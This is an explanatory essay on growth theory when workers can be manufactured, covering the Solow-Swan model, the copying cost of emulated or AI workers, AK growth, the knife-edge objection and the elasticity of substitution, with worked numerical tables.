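# Economic growth when workers can be manufactured

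## How growth models treat labor, and what changes when workers can be built

Economists study long-run growth with models, small sets of equations that link an economy's yearly output of goods and services to its workers, equipment and technical knowledge. In most of these models, people can turn output into more equipment by saving and investing part of it, but they cannot turn it into more workers. Modelers take the size of the workforce, which depends on births and deaths, as given. Because investment cannot add workers, growth from investment alone slows and eventually stops, and lasting growth in output per person has to come from better technology.

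Since the 1990s, a small number of papers have examined what the same models imply without this restriction. If engineers could copy a working human mind onto computer hardware, or build some other machine able to do everything a worker does, factories could produce labor much as they now produce trucks. The papers usually conclude that the economy would then grow far faster than it does today. They disagree about how much faster, largely because they disagree about a few quantities already in the standard model.

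### Output, capital and labor

Output is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year; for a country, this is gross domestic product. Capital is the stock of produced things, such as machines, buildings, roads and vehicles, that help to make other things. Labor is work, counted here in worker-years. A production function is a formula for the output that each combination of inputs yields. Its most general form is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labor.

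The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. It determines pay in a competitive market. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that a firm in such a market will lose workers to a rival if it pays them less than their marginal product, and will want to let them go if it pays them more. Competition sets the rent on a machine in the same way.

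Economists usually also assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. The argument is that a second factory identical to the first, with an identical crew, should make as much as the first. But when Robert Solow built the standard growth model in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), he noted that assuming constant returns in capital and labor amounts to assuming there is no scarce resource, such as land, that nobody can increase.

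The commonest production function with this property is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to one, so returns to scale are constant. Each exponent also equals its input's share of income. Shares of one third for capital and two thirds for labor describe rich countries fairly well. Trammell and Korinek use a capital share of 33 percent in the 2025 revision of their survey, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set labor's exponent at 0.7 in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*.

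With these exponents, doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, much as a second saw helps a lone carpenter get a little more done. Doubling labor alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Doubling both doubles output, as when the shop adds a second carpenter along with the second saw.

An imaginary economy illustrates these proportions. It has 100 workers and 300 units of capital, and it produces 100 units of output a year. Two thirds of the output, about 67 units, goes to wages, so each worker earns about 0.67 units a year. The remaining 33 units go to the owners of capital, a return of about 11 percent a year before depreciation. The capital-output ratio, which is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, is 3. That is roughly realistic, though a little high. The ratio for the United States is about 2.4, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's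 figure of $70 trillion for the capital stock and the output of about $29 trillion that Trammell and Korinek cite for 2024.

### Why growth from investment fades

Solow and the Australian economist Trevor Swan arrived independently at the model that now carries both their names. The Solow-Swan model joins a production function to a rule for how capital builds up. People save a fixed share of output, the saving rate s, and all of it goes into new capital. Meanwhile a fixed share of the existing stock, written δ, wears out or becomes obsolete each year; this loss is depreciation. The yearly change in the capital stock is therefore

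change in K = s × Y − δ × K

(Solow's own version counts output after making good the wear, so δ does not appear in it. Textbooks show it openly.)

Suppose the baseline economy saves 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital a year, while its technology and its 100 workers stay the same. In the first year it invests 20 units, 15 of which replace worn-out capital. Capital grows by the other 5 units, or 1.7 percent, and output grows by a third of that rate, less than 0.6 percent. Growth then slows, because each new unit of capital adds less output than the one before but wears out just as fast.

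| Year | Capital | Output | Growth of output per year | Yearly return on one more unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 0.56% | 11.1% |
| 25 | 389 | 109 | 0.20% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 430 | 113 | 0.08% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 456 | 115 | 0.02% | 8.4% |
| Limit | 462 | 115.5 | 0 | 8.3% |

The process stops when investment only just covers depreciation, at a capital-output ratio of s/δ, here 4. Saving more would raise the level at which output stops growing, but not by much. At a saving rate of 40 percent, output levels off at 163. If people invested everything and consumed nothing, output would level off at 258, a little over one doubling, with capital seventeen times what it was at the start.

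Even when the workforce grows, output per worker can level off in Solow's model, which tracks the ratio of capital to labor. If the workforce grows at rate n, part of each year's investment has to equip the new workers, and the amount needed rises in proportion to capital per worker. Investment per worker also rises with capital per worker, but by less and less. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the two amounts are equal at some level of capital per worker. Below that level, investment is more than enough to equip the new workers, so capital per worker rises. Above it, investment is too low and capital per worker falls, so the economy settles at that level. Capital, labor and output then all grow at rate n, and output per worker is constant.

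The remaining source of growth is technology. If A rises by 1 percent a year, output per worker in this model eventually grows by 1.5 percent a year, with the extra half a percentage point coming from the capital that the additional output pays for. In Trammell and Korinek's interpretation of the record, rich countries have sustained their growth since the Industrial Revolution by making labor about 2 percent more effective each year. Accumulating machines contributed, but it would have petered out without those improvements.

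All of this depends on the assumption that investment cannot produce labor. Solow stated the assumption in a footnote to his paper, where he reconciled one of his results with a theorem that he and Paul Samuelson had published three years earlier. The theorem assumed that every commodity helps to produce every other, whereas in the growth model, Solow wrote, "capital cannot be used to produce labor."

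Solow inherited this treatment of labor. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled that the growth theorists before him had taken the growth of the labor supply as a "demographic-sociological fact." His 1956 paper mentions an older way to close the model, with the wage fixed at a subsistence level, but sets it aside.

For most of history, the older way of treating labor was closer to the truth. Tom Davidson, in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), argues that over the last 10,000 years more output led to more people, so labor accumulated along with capital and technology. The link broke in the late nineteenth century with the demographic transition, when families became smaller in countries that were getting richer. A fixed labor supply has therefore described modern economies well for about 150 years.

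### What an emulated worker is

An emulated worker is a software copy of a particular human brain that can do the work the person could do. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described the concept, which he called an "upload," and its main economic consequences. Robin Hanson, now an economist, had spent nine years in artificial intelligence research and thought it might be a very long time before anyone learned to write a human-level mind from scratch, but copying one seemed easier. Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, change state in response to signals. They would then take one brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run the result as a program. If the unit models were good enough, the program would respond to inputs as the original brain would have, even though its builders did not understand how the brain worked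 at any higher level.

The definition has changed little since. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) defines brain emulations as programs that replicate a brain's wiring, its activity and the way its connections change. Building one requires recording brain activity, reconstructing the wiring and modeling the result on a computer, according to the announcement of the full report, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. The technology to emulate a human brain does not exist, and the Allen Institute estimates in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that it is a few decades away.

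Much of the later literature is about artificial intelligence instead of emulation, but the growth equations are the same as long as the machine can fully replace a worker and factories can make more of it. "Copied labor" here means work from either source. Emulation is easier to reason about because the machine can do any job the scanned person could do.

The first emulated worker would be extremely expensive. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first machine would cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Most of the initial spending is on things that only need to be bought once. Every copy can use the same scan and the same training, so an employer could train a few emulations intensely and then copy the best of them. If the scan and training cost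 $10 billion, spreading that cost over ten million copies would add $1,000 to each.

Each additional copy needs a computer to run on, a supply of energy and, for physical work, a body. Hanson thought that crude eyes and fingers would be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics, but that most other trades would require an android body or one that the emulation operated remotely. A copy needs no childhood or schooling and can work as soon as its hardware is ready. In Hanson's account, the number of emulated workers could therefore grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies, provided that someone paid the factories. The copy itself might pay by taking out a loan for its hardware and repaying it from its wages.

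### The copying cost

The copying cost, c, is the cost of the capital needed to supply as much labor as one human worker, measured in years of that worker's present wage. It covers the computer, the body if the worker has one, and a share of the power stations and buildings that keep them running. If the equipment behind one emulated accountant costs as much as a human accountant now earns in three years, c is 3. Because c is measured in today's wages, it does not change if wages later fall.

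Erdil and Besiroglu's figures can be used to estimate c. They assume that a dollar's worth of machine-learning hardware performs about 2 × 10^18 operations a year. For the brain, they use researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Hardware that matches this costs $15,000 per worker. With an assumed wage of $60,000, c is one quarter. This is probably too low for an emulated worker, because the estimate is for software that uses computation as efficiently as the brain does, and an emulation that tracks individual cells and synapses may need much more of it. The estimate also leaves out the cost of a body. If a manual worker's body cost another $105,000, c would be 2.

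The value of c also determines when copying workers is a better investment than ordinary capital, meaning equipment and structures other than the hardware and bodies of copied workers. An emulated worker costs c years' wages to create and, while wages stay at their present level, earns its financier one year's wage each year, a yield of 1/c before upkeep. Ordinary capital in the baseline economy yields one ninth, so copying is the better investment whenever c is below 9. At a c of 2, copying yields 50 percent a year, compared with 11 percent for ordinary capital. Trammell and Korinek reach an equivalent condition for a robot whose price in units of output never changes. They add that the robot can become profitable without getting cheaper, because wages eventually rise enough in a growing economy.

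In the baseline economy, building a second workforce as large as the first would take 67c units of capital. If c is 2, that is 133 units, or sixteen months of the economy's output. Giving the new workers as much capital to work with as the existing ones have would take another 300 units. These are large amounts, but enough saving could cover them, whereas in the Solow-Swan model no amount of saving can add workers.

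### Three different claims about growth

Analyzing copied labor requires converting between growth rates and doubling times. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^(gt) over t years, so it doubles when gt reaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The doubling time is therefore about 0.693 divided by g. The year-on-year percentage is almost equal to the continuous rate when growth is slow, but exceeds it by more as growth gets faster, because the growth achieved early in the year itself grows before the year ends.

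| Continuous rate per year | Growth over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.02% | 35 years |
| 4.6% | 4.7% | 15 years |
| 26% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 69% | 100% | 1 year |
| 832% | output multiplies by 4,096 | 1 month |

Hanson estimates that the world economy has doubled about every 15 years in recent decades, which puts it near the second row. Predictions for an economy with copied labor range across the rows below that, and they combine claims that need separate support.

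The most modest claim is that the economy moves from one steady growth rate to a higher one and stays there. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson calculated that such a shift would cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 18 months.

Growth that accelerates without limit, meaning that the percentage rate itself keeps rising, is different from rapid growth. The acceleration can be slow. A growth rate that started at 2 percent and rose by a tenth of itself every century would rise without limit, but it would take about 2,800 years to reach 30 percent. Growth can also be rapid without accelerating, as in an economy that doubles every two years indefinitely.

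The boldest claim is that output doubles every month, which is thirty-two times the continuous growth rate of an economy that grows by 30 percent a year. Defending that claim requires knowing how quickly factories, power stations and computers can produce more of themselves, and this information has to be supplied to a growth model. Published estimates differ. Hanson, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, considers a doubling every month or so plausible, while *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a doubling time of about a year, assuming full automation and otherwise unchanged production methods.

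Claims about "explosive growth" are easy to confuse because the term covers different growth paths. Erdil and Besiroglu define it as world output more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, and they give three arguments that growth could reach that threshold. First, technology could improve as the economy expands, so that the growth rate keeps climbing. Second, the stock of digital workers could grow fast while technology stands still, which would make the growth rate high but constant. Third, automating a great deal of work within a brief period could cause a surge in output, possibly a temporary one. All three count as explosive by this definition, but growth accelerates without limit only if technology keeps improving along with the economy. Trammell and Korinek separate these cases in their table of scenarios, using one symbol for a permanently higher growth rate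 and others for growth explosions.

Copied labor supports only the claim of faster growth if returns to scale are constant and technology doesn't change. When saving can add to labor as well as capital, the diminishing returns that stopped the baseline economy's growth at 115 no longer apply. The Solow-Swan model then becomes an AK model, where output is proportional to the total stock of capital.

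## Growth when labor and capital can both be reproduced

Suppose savers in the baseline economy can invest in either ordinary capital or emulated workers. Technology stays the same, the 100 human workers keep working, and an emulation can do any job a person can. Trammell and Korinek include a model of this kind, with robots instead of emulations, in the 2025 revision of their survey.

### Dividing investment between workers and equipment

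Let E be the amount of ordinary capital, H the number of human workers and M the number of copied workers. A copy is a perfect replacement for a person, so the two kinds of worker simply add up:

Y = A × E^(1/3) × (H + M)^(2/3)

If the copying cost c is 1, a copy costs one year's present wage, or 0.67 units of output, so one unit of capital buys 1.5 copies. Savers compare the return on copies with the return on ordinary capital. In a Cobb-Douglas function, an input's marginal product is its exponent times output per unit of that input. One more unit of ordinary capital therefore yields (1/3) × Y/E a year. The same unit spent on copies yields 1.5 × (2/3) × Y/(H + M), which equals Y/(H + M).

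In the baseline economy, the return on equipment is 11 percent and the return on copying is 100 percent, so savers at first buy only copies. As the copies multiply, equipment becomes scarce relative to workers. The return on copying falls and the return on equipment rises until the two are equal. This happens when E = (H + M)/3, so that each worker has a third of a unit of equipment, one ninth of the baseline amount.

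From then on, savers buy copies and equipment in fixed proportions. Another copy costs 0.67 units of capital and its equipment costs 0.33, so each unit of capital buys one equipped worker. A worker with 3 units of equipment produces 1 unit of output a year, and a worker with a ninth as much equipment produces (1/9)^(1/3), or about 0.48. Each additional unit of capital adds another 0.48 units of annual output. Returns don't diminish, because neither input grows faster than the other.

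With K now standing for all capital, including the copies, output is

Y = 0.48 × K + 32

The 32 units are the contribution of the 100 human workers, whom nobody had to pay to build. That contribution never grows, so it matters less and less, and output becomes proportional to K. This is the AK model. The "A" in its name stands for output per unit of capital, here 0.48, and not for the level of technology alone. In Trammell and Korinek's general version, where α is the exponent on ordinary capital and one unit of capital buys θ copies, output per unit of capital is

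A × α^α × (1 − α)^(1 − α) × θ^(1 − α)

A is again the level of technology. The baseline values of 0.69 for A, one third for α and 1.5 for θ give 0.48.

### Lasting growth that need not be fast

The rule for how capital builds up has not changed: each year's change in K is s × Y − δ × K. Once the human contribution is negligible, dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of output:

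growth rate = s × 0.48 − δ

The formula is older than the Solow-Swan model. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), Solow recalled that the growth theory of the 1940s, associated with Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, also made growth the product of the investment share and the ratio of output to capital. One reason to distrust the formula was its implication that a country could grow faster permanently just by investing more, since it was hard to see why so few poor countries had done so. Diminishing returns to capital removed that implication, but it returns when labor can also be copied.

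With depreciation at 5 percent, the growth rate depends heavily on saving:

| Saving rate | Long-run growth (continuous rate per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | – |
| 20% | 4.6% | 15 years |
| 40% | 14% | 4.9 years |
| 65% | 26% | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 43% | 1.6 years |

An economy that saves a fifth of its output would thus double every 15 years, only somewhat faster than the world economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) puts average historical world growth at 3.5 percent a year, which means doubling about every 20 years. The bigger difference is that today's growth relies on improving technology and a growing population, and this economy has neither. Growing 30 percent a year, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, would require saving about 65 percent of output. The 43 percent in the last row is a ceiling,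 because it leaves people nothing to consume. These figures don't show whether people would save more once investment paid so well.

Output grows faster during the transition than in the long run. Trammell and Korinek treat capital as a single stock that its owners can freely switch between uses. Under that assumption, output would jump from 100 to 176 as soon as copying became possible. In practice, owners cannot turn a warehouse into computers. If savers instead put all new investment into copies and let the old equipment wear out, the economy reaches the right proportions of copies and equipment after about ten years. The table shows that path for a saving rate of 20 percent.

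| Year | Output without copying | Output with copying (c = 1) | Growth per year with copying | Copied workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 18% | 0 |
| 10 | 105 | 270 | 5.2% | 460 |
| 25 | 109 | 570 | 4.9% | 1,100 |
| 50 | 113 | 1,900 | 4.7% | 3,800 |
| 100 | 115 | 19,000 | 4.6% | 40,000 |

Growth surges at first because the economy already owns equipment, so each of the first manufactured workers has far more to work with than later ones will. An observer in the first few years could easily mistake this surge for the permanent growth rate.

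### When building workers first pays

Trammell and Korinek express the threshold for copying as a condition on capital per human worker before anyone has built a copy:

K/H > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

The term 1/θ is the price of a copy in units of output. With the baseline numbers, the right-hand side is c/3. The economy has 3 units of capital per worker, so copying is profitable when c is below 9.

The condition can come to hold in two ways. Copies can get cheaper, which lowers the right-hand side. The left-hand side also rises in any economy where technology improves, because capital per worker grows along with output per worker. Wages rise too, while the price of a copy in units of output stays the same. Suppose copying costs 36 years of today's wages, four times too much. If capital and wages per worker grow by 2 percent a year, they quadruple in about 70 years, and copying then becomes worthwhile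 even though its price has not fallen. If copying costs 900 years of today's wages, it takes about 230 years to become worthwhile.

Trammell and Korinek expect this to happen eventually whatever the machines cost, and they trace the idea that high wages encourage automation back at least to a 1962 book by the economic historian John Habakkuk. In the 2023 version of their survey, they credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, with noticing that such a model fits emulations well, because emulations are technically possible from the beginning but too expensive while capital is scarce.

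The conclusion depends on technology continuing to improve. Without that improvement, capital per worker in the baseline economy levels off at 4.6 units, and copying is never profitable if c is above about 14. The conclusion also requires the price of a copy to stay constant while wages rise, which will not happen if making copies takes a lot of human work.

Even where copying pays, investment alone may not keep the economy growing. Just past the threshold, another unit of capital adds only 0.11 units of output a year. An economy that saves a fifth of that output invests 0.022 units but loses 0.05 to depreciation. At that saving rate, lasting growth without better technology requires a c below about 2.7, well below the 9 at which copies start to pay. If technology kept improving at its historical pace, closing the gap would take roughly another sixty years. So wages alone can bring the first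 copied workers into use, but rapid growth could come much later.

### The argument, premise by premise

The derivation uses five assumptions:

1. A copied worker can do every job that a human worker can do.
2. Another copy costs the same amount of output however many copies already exist.
3. Doubling all workers and all ordinary capital doubles output, so production needs nothing else that is scarce.
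4. Copying a worker yields at least as much as buying more equipment.
5. People invest more than enough to replace what wears out.

Output can therefore grow forever at a steady rate, even if technology never improves and the copies are only as capable as the people they replace.

Some of these premises matter more than others. If copying is not yet profitable, the economy behaves as in Solow's model until it is. If people save too little, growth eventually stops. At a saving rate of 10 percent, output levels off at about eight times its present level. Copies do not need to be able to do every job, because growth can continue if they can do the jobs involved in making capital goods. Most of the theoretical criticism has been about the assumption of constant returns.

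### Does the exponent have to be exactly one?

AK models have a poor reputation among growth economists. Critics describe them as balanced on a knife edge because they produce steady growth only if the exponent on capital is exactly one. If the exponent is slightly below one, returns diminish and growth dies out. If it is slightly above one, growth speeds up until output becomes infinite at a finite date.

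Solow gave an example with an exponent of 1.05. Adding 20 percent to the capital stock then raises output by a little over 21 percent, which might be too close to 20 percent to tell apart in real data. Yet if the capital stock is worth one year's output and people save 10 percent, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. Solow wrote that anyone counting on exactly constant returns would have to "believe in the tooth fairy." The Foundation for American Innovation applies the same criticism to AI, arguing that the explosive growth in Davidson's report and in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper is a trivial consequence of knife-edge assumptions.

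Solow was criticizing models in which production needed human workers and investment could not make more of them. If capital's own exponent is one third, something else has to add two thirds to bring the total to one. One candidate was knowledge that spreads from each firm's investment to all other firms, but there is no reason to expect this effect to be exactly that size. Solow also pointed out that such models need increasing returns to scale for labor to have a positive marginal product.

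An economy with copied labor does not need this coincidence. The exponent on ordinary capital is still one third, and the other two thirds belong to labor, which investment can now produce. The exponents on inputs that investment can produce therefore add up to one, because people can now duplicate a whole factory, including its workers. Trammell and Korinek apply the same argument to the whole planet, reasoning that "doubling the earth," with all its labor and capital, would presumably double its output. Exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 would work equally well, as would many production functions that are not Cobb-Douglas.

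Economists knew before Solow's criticism that growth of this kind does not need a linear technology. *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (Rebelo 1990) studies an economy where physical capital and human capital (people's skills) each help to produce more of both. Constant returns to the two together are enough for perpetual growth, though each has diminishing returns alone. Output looks proportional to "capital" only when the two are added together in their best proportions.

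Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, argued that every growth model is linear somewhere and that its author should be able to justify where. He placed the linearity in human reproduction, because people have children in proportion to their number. A similar justification applies to copied workers, because twice as many copies in twice as many factories can build twice as many new copies and factories.

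Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, note that the duplication argument does not apply to the production of scientific knowledge or human capital. Knowledge is not an obstacle as long as technology stays constant, since a duplicate factory can use the original's designs. Copying workers also differs from schooling them, because a copy of a trained accountant already has the training. Land and natural resources are a more serious problem. People cannot double them, so the exponents on the inputs that people *can* reproduce probably add up to slightly less than one.

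How much this matters depends on the time horizon. The next table starts from the c = 1 economy in its best proportions, with 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, and leaves out the human workers. It varies only the combined exponent on copied labor and ordinary capital.

| Combined exponent | Output after 50 years, as a multiple of the start | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7 | growth stops once capital has grown about 480,000-fold |
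| 1 | 10 | growth continues at 4.6% a year |
| 1.05 | 16 | output becomes infinite after about 290 years |

Solow's criticism is right about the eventual outcomes, which differ greatly. But over fifty years, all three economies grow quickly without any new technology, while the baseline economy without copying grows by 13 percent. The knife-edge objection is therefore a strong one against a claim of steady growth forever, but not against a claim about the first several doublings.

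Dalgaard and Kreiner add that sustained growth does not require returns to be constant throughout. Their subject is knowledge, but they build on a 1990 result by Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli, who showed that capital accumulation can sustain growth as long as the marginal product of capital never falls below a high enough floor. Copying creates such a floor. In the c = 1 economy, the return on copying starts at 100 percent, drops for ten years as workers outnumber the available equipment, and then settles at 48 percent.

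This also answers another of the Foundation for American Innovation's objections. The foundation compares AI workers to migrant laborers in Qatar, whose marginal product is very low because their supply is practically unlimited. Adding workers alone does lower their marginal product, as when equipment per worker falls from 3 units to a third of a unit. The fall stops there because savers then find it worthwhile to buy equipment for each new worker.

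### When copies can make only capital goods

This section has so far assumed that copies do every job, but growth can continue if they can do just the jobs that lead to more copies and more equipment. Rebelo stated the general principle that an economy can grow forever if it has a "core" of capital goods whose production uses no fixed factor, directly or indirectly. If copies assemble computers but only people can run the mines or the chip plants, every computer still indirectly requires human labor.

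Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, worked out what this means for machines that replace workers. Their model economy has separate industries for consumer goods, capital goods, education and robot services, and each can use human or robot labor. The crucial requirement, which they call self-replication, is that when the robot industry has as much equipment as it can use, the labor of one robot must produce more than one robot's worth of new labor.

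In the worked example, equipment and labor are hard to substitute for each other in making robots. However much equipment there is, one worker's labor can produce at most two units of robot services. A robot that does less than half as much work as a person therefore cannot replace itself, and the economy ends up like the one in Solow's model, with no long-run growth. If a robot does more than half a person's work, income grows without limit, provided that some households are patient enough to keep investing. When equipment and labor are easier to substitute, as in the Cobb-Douglas baseline, the robot industry automatically meets the requirement that robots can do more than replace themselves.

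Whether rising wages can make copying profitable also depends on whether robots can make robots. If they can, their price has an upper limit that does not depend on human wages. If they cannot, making each robot takes some human labor, so its price rises with wages, and the threshold for profitable copying rises too. In a simplified version of the model, Trammell and Korinek show that if robots can do all work except making robots, the economy's maximum output rises but growth still ends.

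This makes bodies important for emulated workers. An emulation with only a screen and a keyboard could replace novelists and accountants, but it could not build a power station. Such copies would make the economy richer without making it self-reproducing. Conversely, growth could last even if some goods always needed human workers. Ray and Mookherjee give live music and handmade pottery as possible examples, and they find that income can still grow without limit as long as the capital-goods and robot industries do not need people.

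Consumption may grow more slowly than capital, however. In Rebelo's two-sector model, one industry uses capital to make more capital, and the other combines capital with a fixed factor to make consumer goods. Suppose the fixed factor is human labor, with an exponent of two thirds, and the capital consists of copies and equipment that produce 0.48 units of new capital per unit a year. If half of the capital goes into making more capital, the stock grows by 19 percent a year and doubles in under four years. Consumption grows at a third of that rate, 6.3 percent, and takes eleven years to double. If consumer industries could substitute capital for people less easily, consumption would grow even more slowly.

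The growth rate of such an economy depends on how one measures output. The stock of factories, power stations and computers grows by 19 percent a year, but their price relative to consumer goods falls by nearly 13 percent a year. Rebelo shows that total income, measured by the consumer goods it could buy, grows no faster than consumption. The industrial sector can therefore double every few years while living standards improve much more slowly.

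## How easily copied labor can replace other capital

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes how easily producers can substitute workers for equipment. In the c = 1 economy, savers cut equipment per worker to a ninth of its former level, and output per worker fell by only about half. Most measurements suggest that real producers are less flexible. With less flexibility, copied labor can still sustain growth, but the growth is slower, and making copies cheaper speeds it up less.

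### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor that firms use when the price of labor relative to capital changes by one percent. With w for the wage and r for the yearly rent on a unit of capital,

σ = d log(K/L) / d log(w/r)

The higher the elasticity of substitution, σ, the more readily firms switch to whichever input has become relatively cheaper. If σ is 0.5 and wages rise 10 percent relative to the rental price of capital, firms use about 5 percent more capital per worker. If σ is zero, they keep the same ratio of capital to workers because production needs fixed proportions, as when each truck needs one driver and a second driver adds nothing.

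The British economists John Hicks and Joan Robinson independently developed the elasticity of substitution, σ, in the early 1930s. Hicks was studying how national income divides between wages and profits, according to Chirinko's (2008) survey of attempts to measure σ. If wages rise 10 percent and firms use only 5 percent more capital per worker, their spending on labor rises relative to their spending on capital, so labor's share of income goes up. When σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, capital per worker rises by the same percentage as wages, and income shares stay constant.

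To vary σ, economists use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, trace it to Solow's 1956 paper and give a version that measures every input relative to a starting point. For the baseline economy, with E for ordinary capital and N for all workers, human or copied, it is

Y = 100 × [1/3 × (E/300)^ρ + 2/3 × (N/100)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

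At the starting point, output is 100 and capital earns a third of it whatever the value of σ. The value matters only once the economy moves away from there. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function. At a σ of 0.5 it simplifies to

1/Y = 1/E + 2/(3N)

Doubling the equipment then raises output from 100 to 120. Output would rise to 126 in the Cobb-Douglas case and stay at 100 if σ were zero.

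### Two elasticities that are easy to confuse

An emulated carpenter can fully replace a human carpenter but needs a saw as much as the human did. The elasticity of substitution between copies and people is therefore infinite by assumption. Here, σ stands for a separate elasticity, the one between labor of either kind and ordinary capital.

The two are easy to mix up because many economists count robots as capital. Trammell and Korinek describe transformative AI as arriving when capital becomes a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own, which means an elasticity above 1. But in their model with robots and equipment, the elasticity between equipment and labor stays at exactly 1. Both descriptions fit the same economy because savers can buy robots, which lets capital as a whole replace people even though equipment still can't replace the work that people and robots do.

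Everyday examples also blur the distinction between copied labor and other capital. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) uses self-checkout machines that replace cashiers to illustrate high substitutability between capital and labor. These machines do part of a cashier's job, so in the terms used here they are closer to copied labor. The shelves, freezers and building are ordinary capital, and the store needs them whether people or machines run the checkout.

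Firms have never been able to buy a complete substitute for a worker, so the historical evidence is mostly about how easily they can substitute equipment for workers. An estimate of σ below 1 is therefore no reason to doubt that copies could replace people. Whether copies could do every task is a separate question, and it involves a different elasticity, the one between tasks.

### Growth with a fixed workforce

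Suppose first that nobody can build workers, so N stays at 100 while E grows. Equipment then keeps growing only while s × Y/E exceeds δ, so whether growth continues depends on how far output per unit of equipment, Y/E, falls as equipment accumulates.

If σ is below 1, output has an upper limit. In the formula for a σ of 0.5, the term 1/E shrinks toward zero as equipment accumulates, but 2/(3N) stays constant, so output can never exceed 150. With 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, output stops growing at 112.5. If σ is exactly 1, output has no upper limit, but growth still ends, as in the Solow-Swan baseline.

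Above 1, the result changes. Equipment can then do enough of the work that output per unit of capital never falls below

1/9 × (1/3)^(1/(σ − 1))

and if this floor is high enough, investment alone keeps the economy growing. According to Chirinko, Solow was the first to notice the possibility, in 1956.

A σ above 1 is necessary for such growth but does not guarantee it. At a σ of 2, the floor in the baseline economy is 0.037, less than the 0.05 lost to depreciation, so growth would stop even if people invested their entire output. Investing everything would sustain growth only if σ were above about 2.4. At a saving rate of 20 percent, no value of σ is high enough, because the floor can't exceed one ninth, and a fifth of that is 0.022, still less than depreciation.

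### Growth with a manufactured workforce

Now let savers buy copies as well. The duplication argument from the Cobb-Douglas case works for any production function with constant returns to scale. If one unit of capital, spent on some mixture of copies and equipment, produces B units of output a year, two units spent the same way produce 2B, and long-run growth is again

s × B − δ

The argument never mentions σ, so growth can last at any value of it, provided that s × B is greater than δ.

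An economy that can manufacture workers can grow even if workers and equipment must be used in fixed proportions (σ = 0). With c at 1, a new worker costs 0.67 units of capital and needs the same 3 units of equipment that workers have today. The worker and equipment together cost 3.67 units and produce 1 unit of output a year, so B is 0.27. An economy that saves 20 percent of its output would grow slowly, by about 0.5 percent a year, by building more copies of the workers and equipment it already has. The same economy could not grow at all with a fixed workforce.

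Growth theorists have reached a similar result for skills. *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* (Chilarescu, 2025) notes that one-sector models need a σ of at least 1 for lasting growth. The paper's own model has two sectors, one producing goods and the other human capital, and both use physical capital and skills. Because people can accumulate both inputs, growth lasts even when the elasticities are below 1. In one numerical example, elasticities of 0.91 and 0.87 give growth of nearly 10 percent a year, and raising them to 1.18 and 1.11 gives about 11 percent. The parameters are illustrative, but the examples show no abrupt change in growth at a σ of 1.

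### How σ sets the speed

A higher σ speeds up growth because it lets producers make more use of cheap labor. In the baseline economy, a year of work costs as much as a year's rent on 6 units of equipment. When savers can build both, their relative price depends on the cost of building them, and a copy costs as much as 0.67c units of equipment. The relative price of labor therefore falls by a factor of 9/c. By the definition of σ, equipment per worker falls by a factor of (9/c)^σ.

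When c is 1, the relative price falls ninefold. If σ is zero, each worker keeps 3 units of equipment. If σ is 0.5, each worker gets 1 unit. An equipped worker then costs 1.67 units of capital and produces 0.6 units of output, so B is 0.36. In the Cobb-Douglas case, B is 0.48, as before.

The general formula for the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year is

1/B = [1/3 × 9^(1 − σ) + 2/3 × c^(1 − σ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

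At today's wages and rents, ordinary capital pays for itself in 9 years and a copy in c years. The formula is a kind of average of these two payback times, weighted by the income shares of capital and labor. When σ is zero, it is the ordinary weighted average, 3 + 2c/3. As σ rises, the shorter payback time gets more weight. When c is 9, the payback times are equal and σ makes no difference.

The table gives B for several values of σ, along with the doubling time at 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation.

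| σ | c = 1 | c = 0.1 | Copies free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 (150 years) | 0.33 (46 years) | 0.33 (42 years) |
| 0.3 | 0.32 (49 years) | 0.47 (15 years) | 0.53 (12 years) |
| 0.5 | 0.36 (32 years) | 0.68 (8 years) | 1.0 (4.6 years) |
| 0.7 | 0.41 (22 years) | 1.1 (4.2 years) | 4.3 (10 months) |
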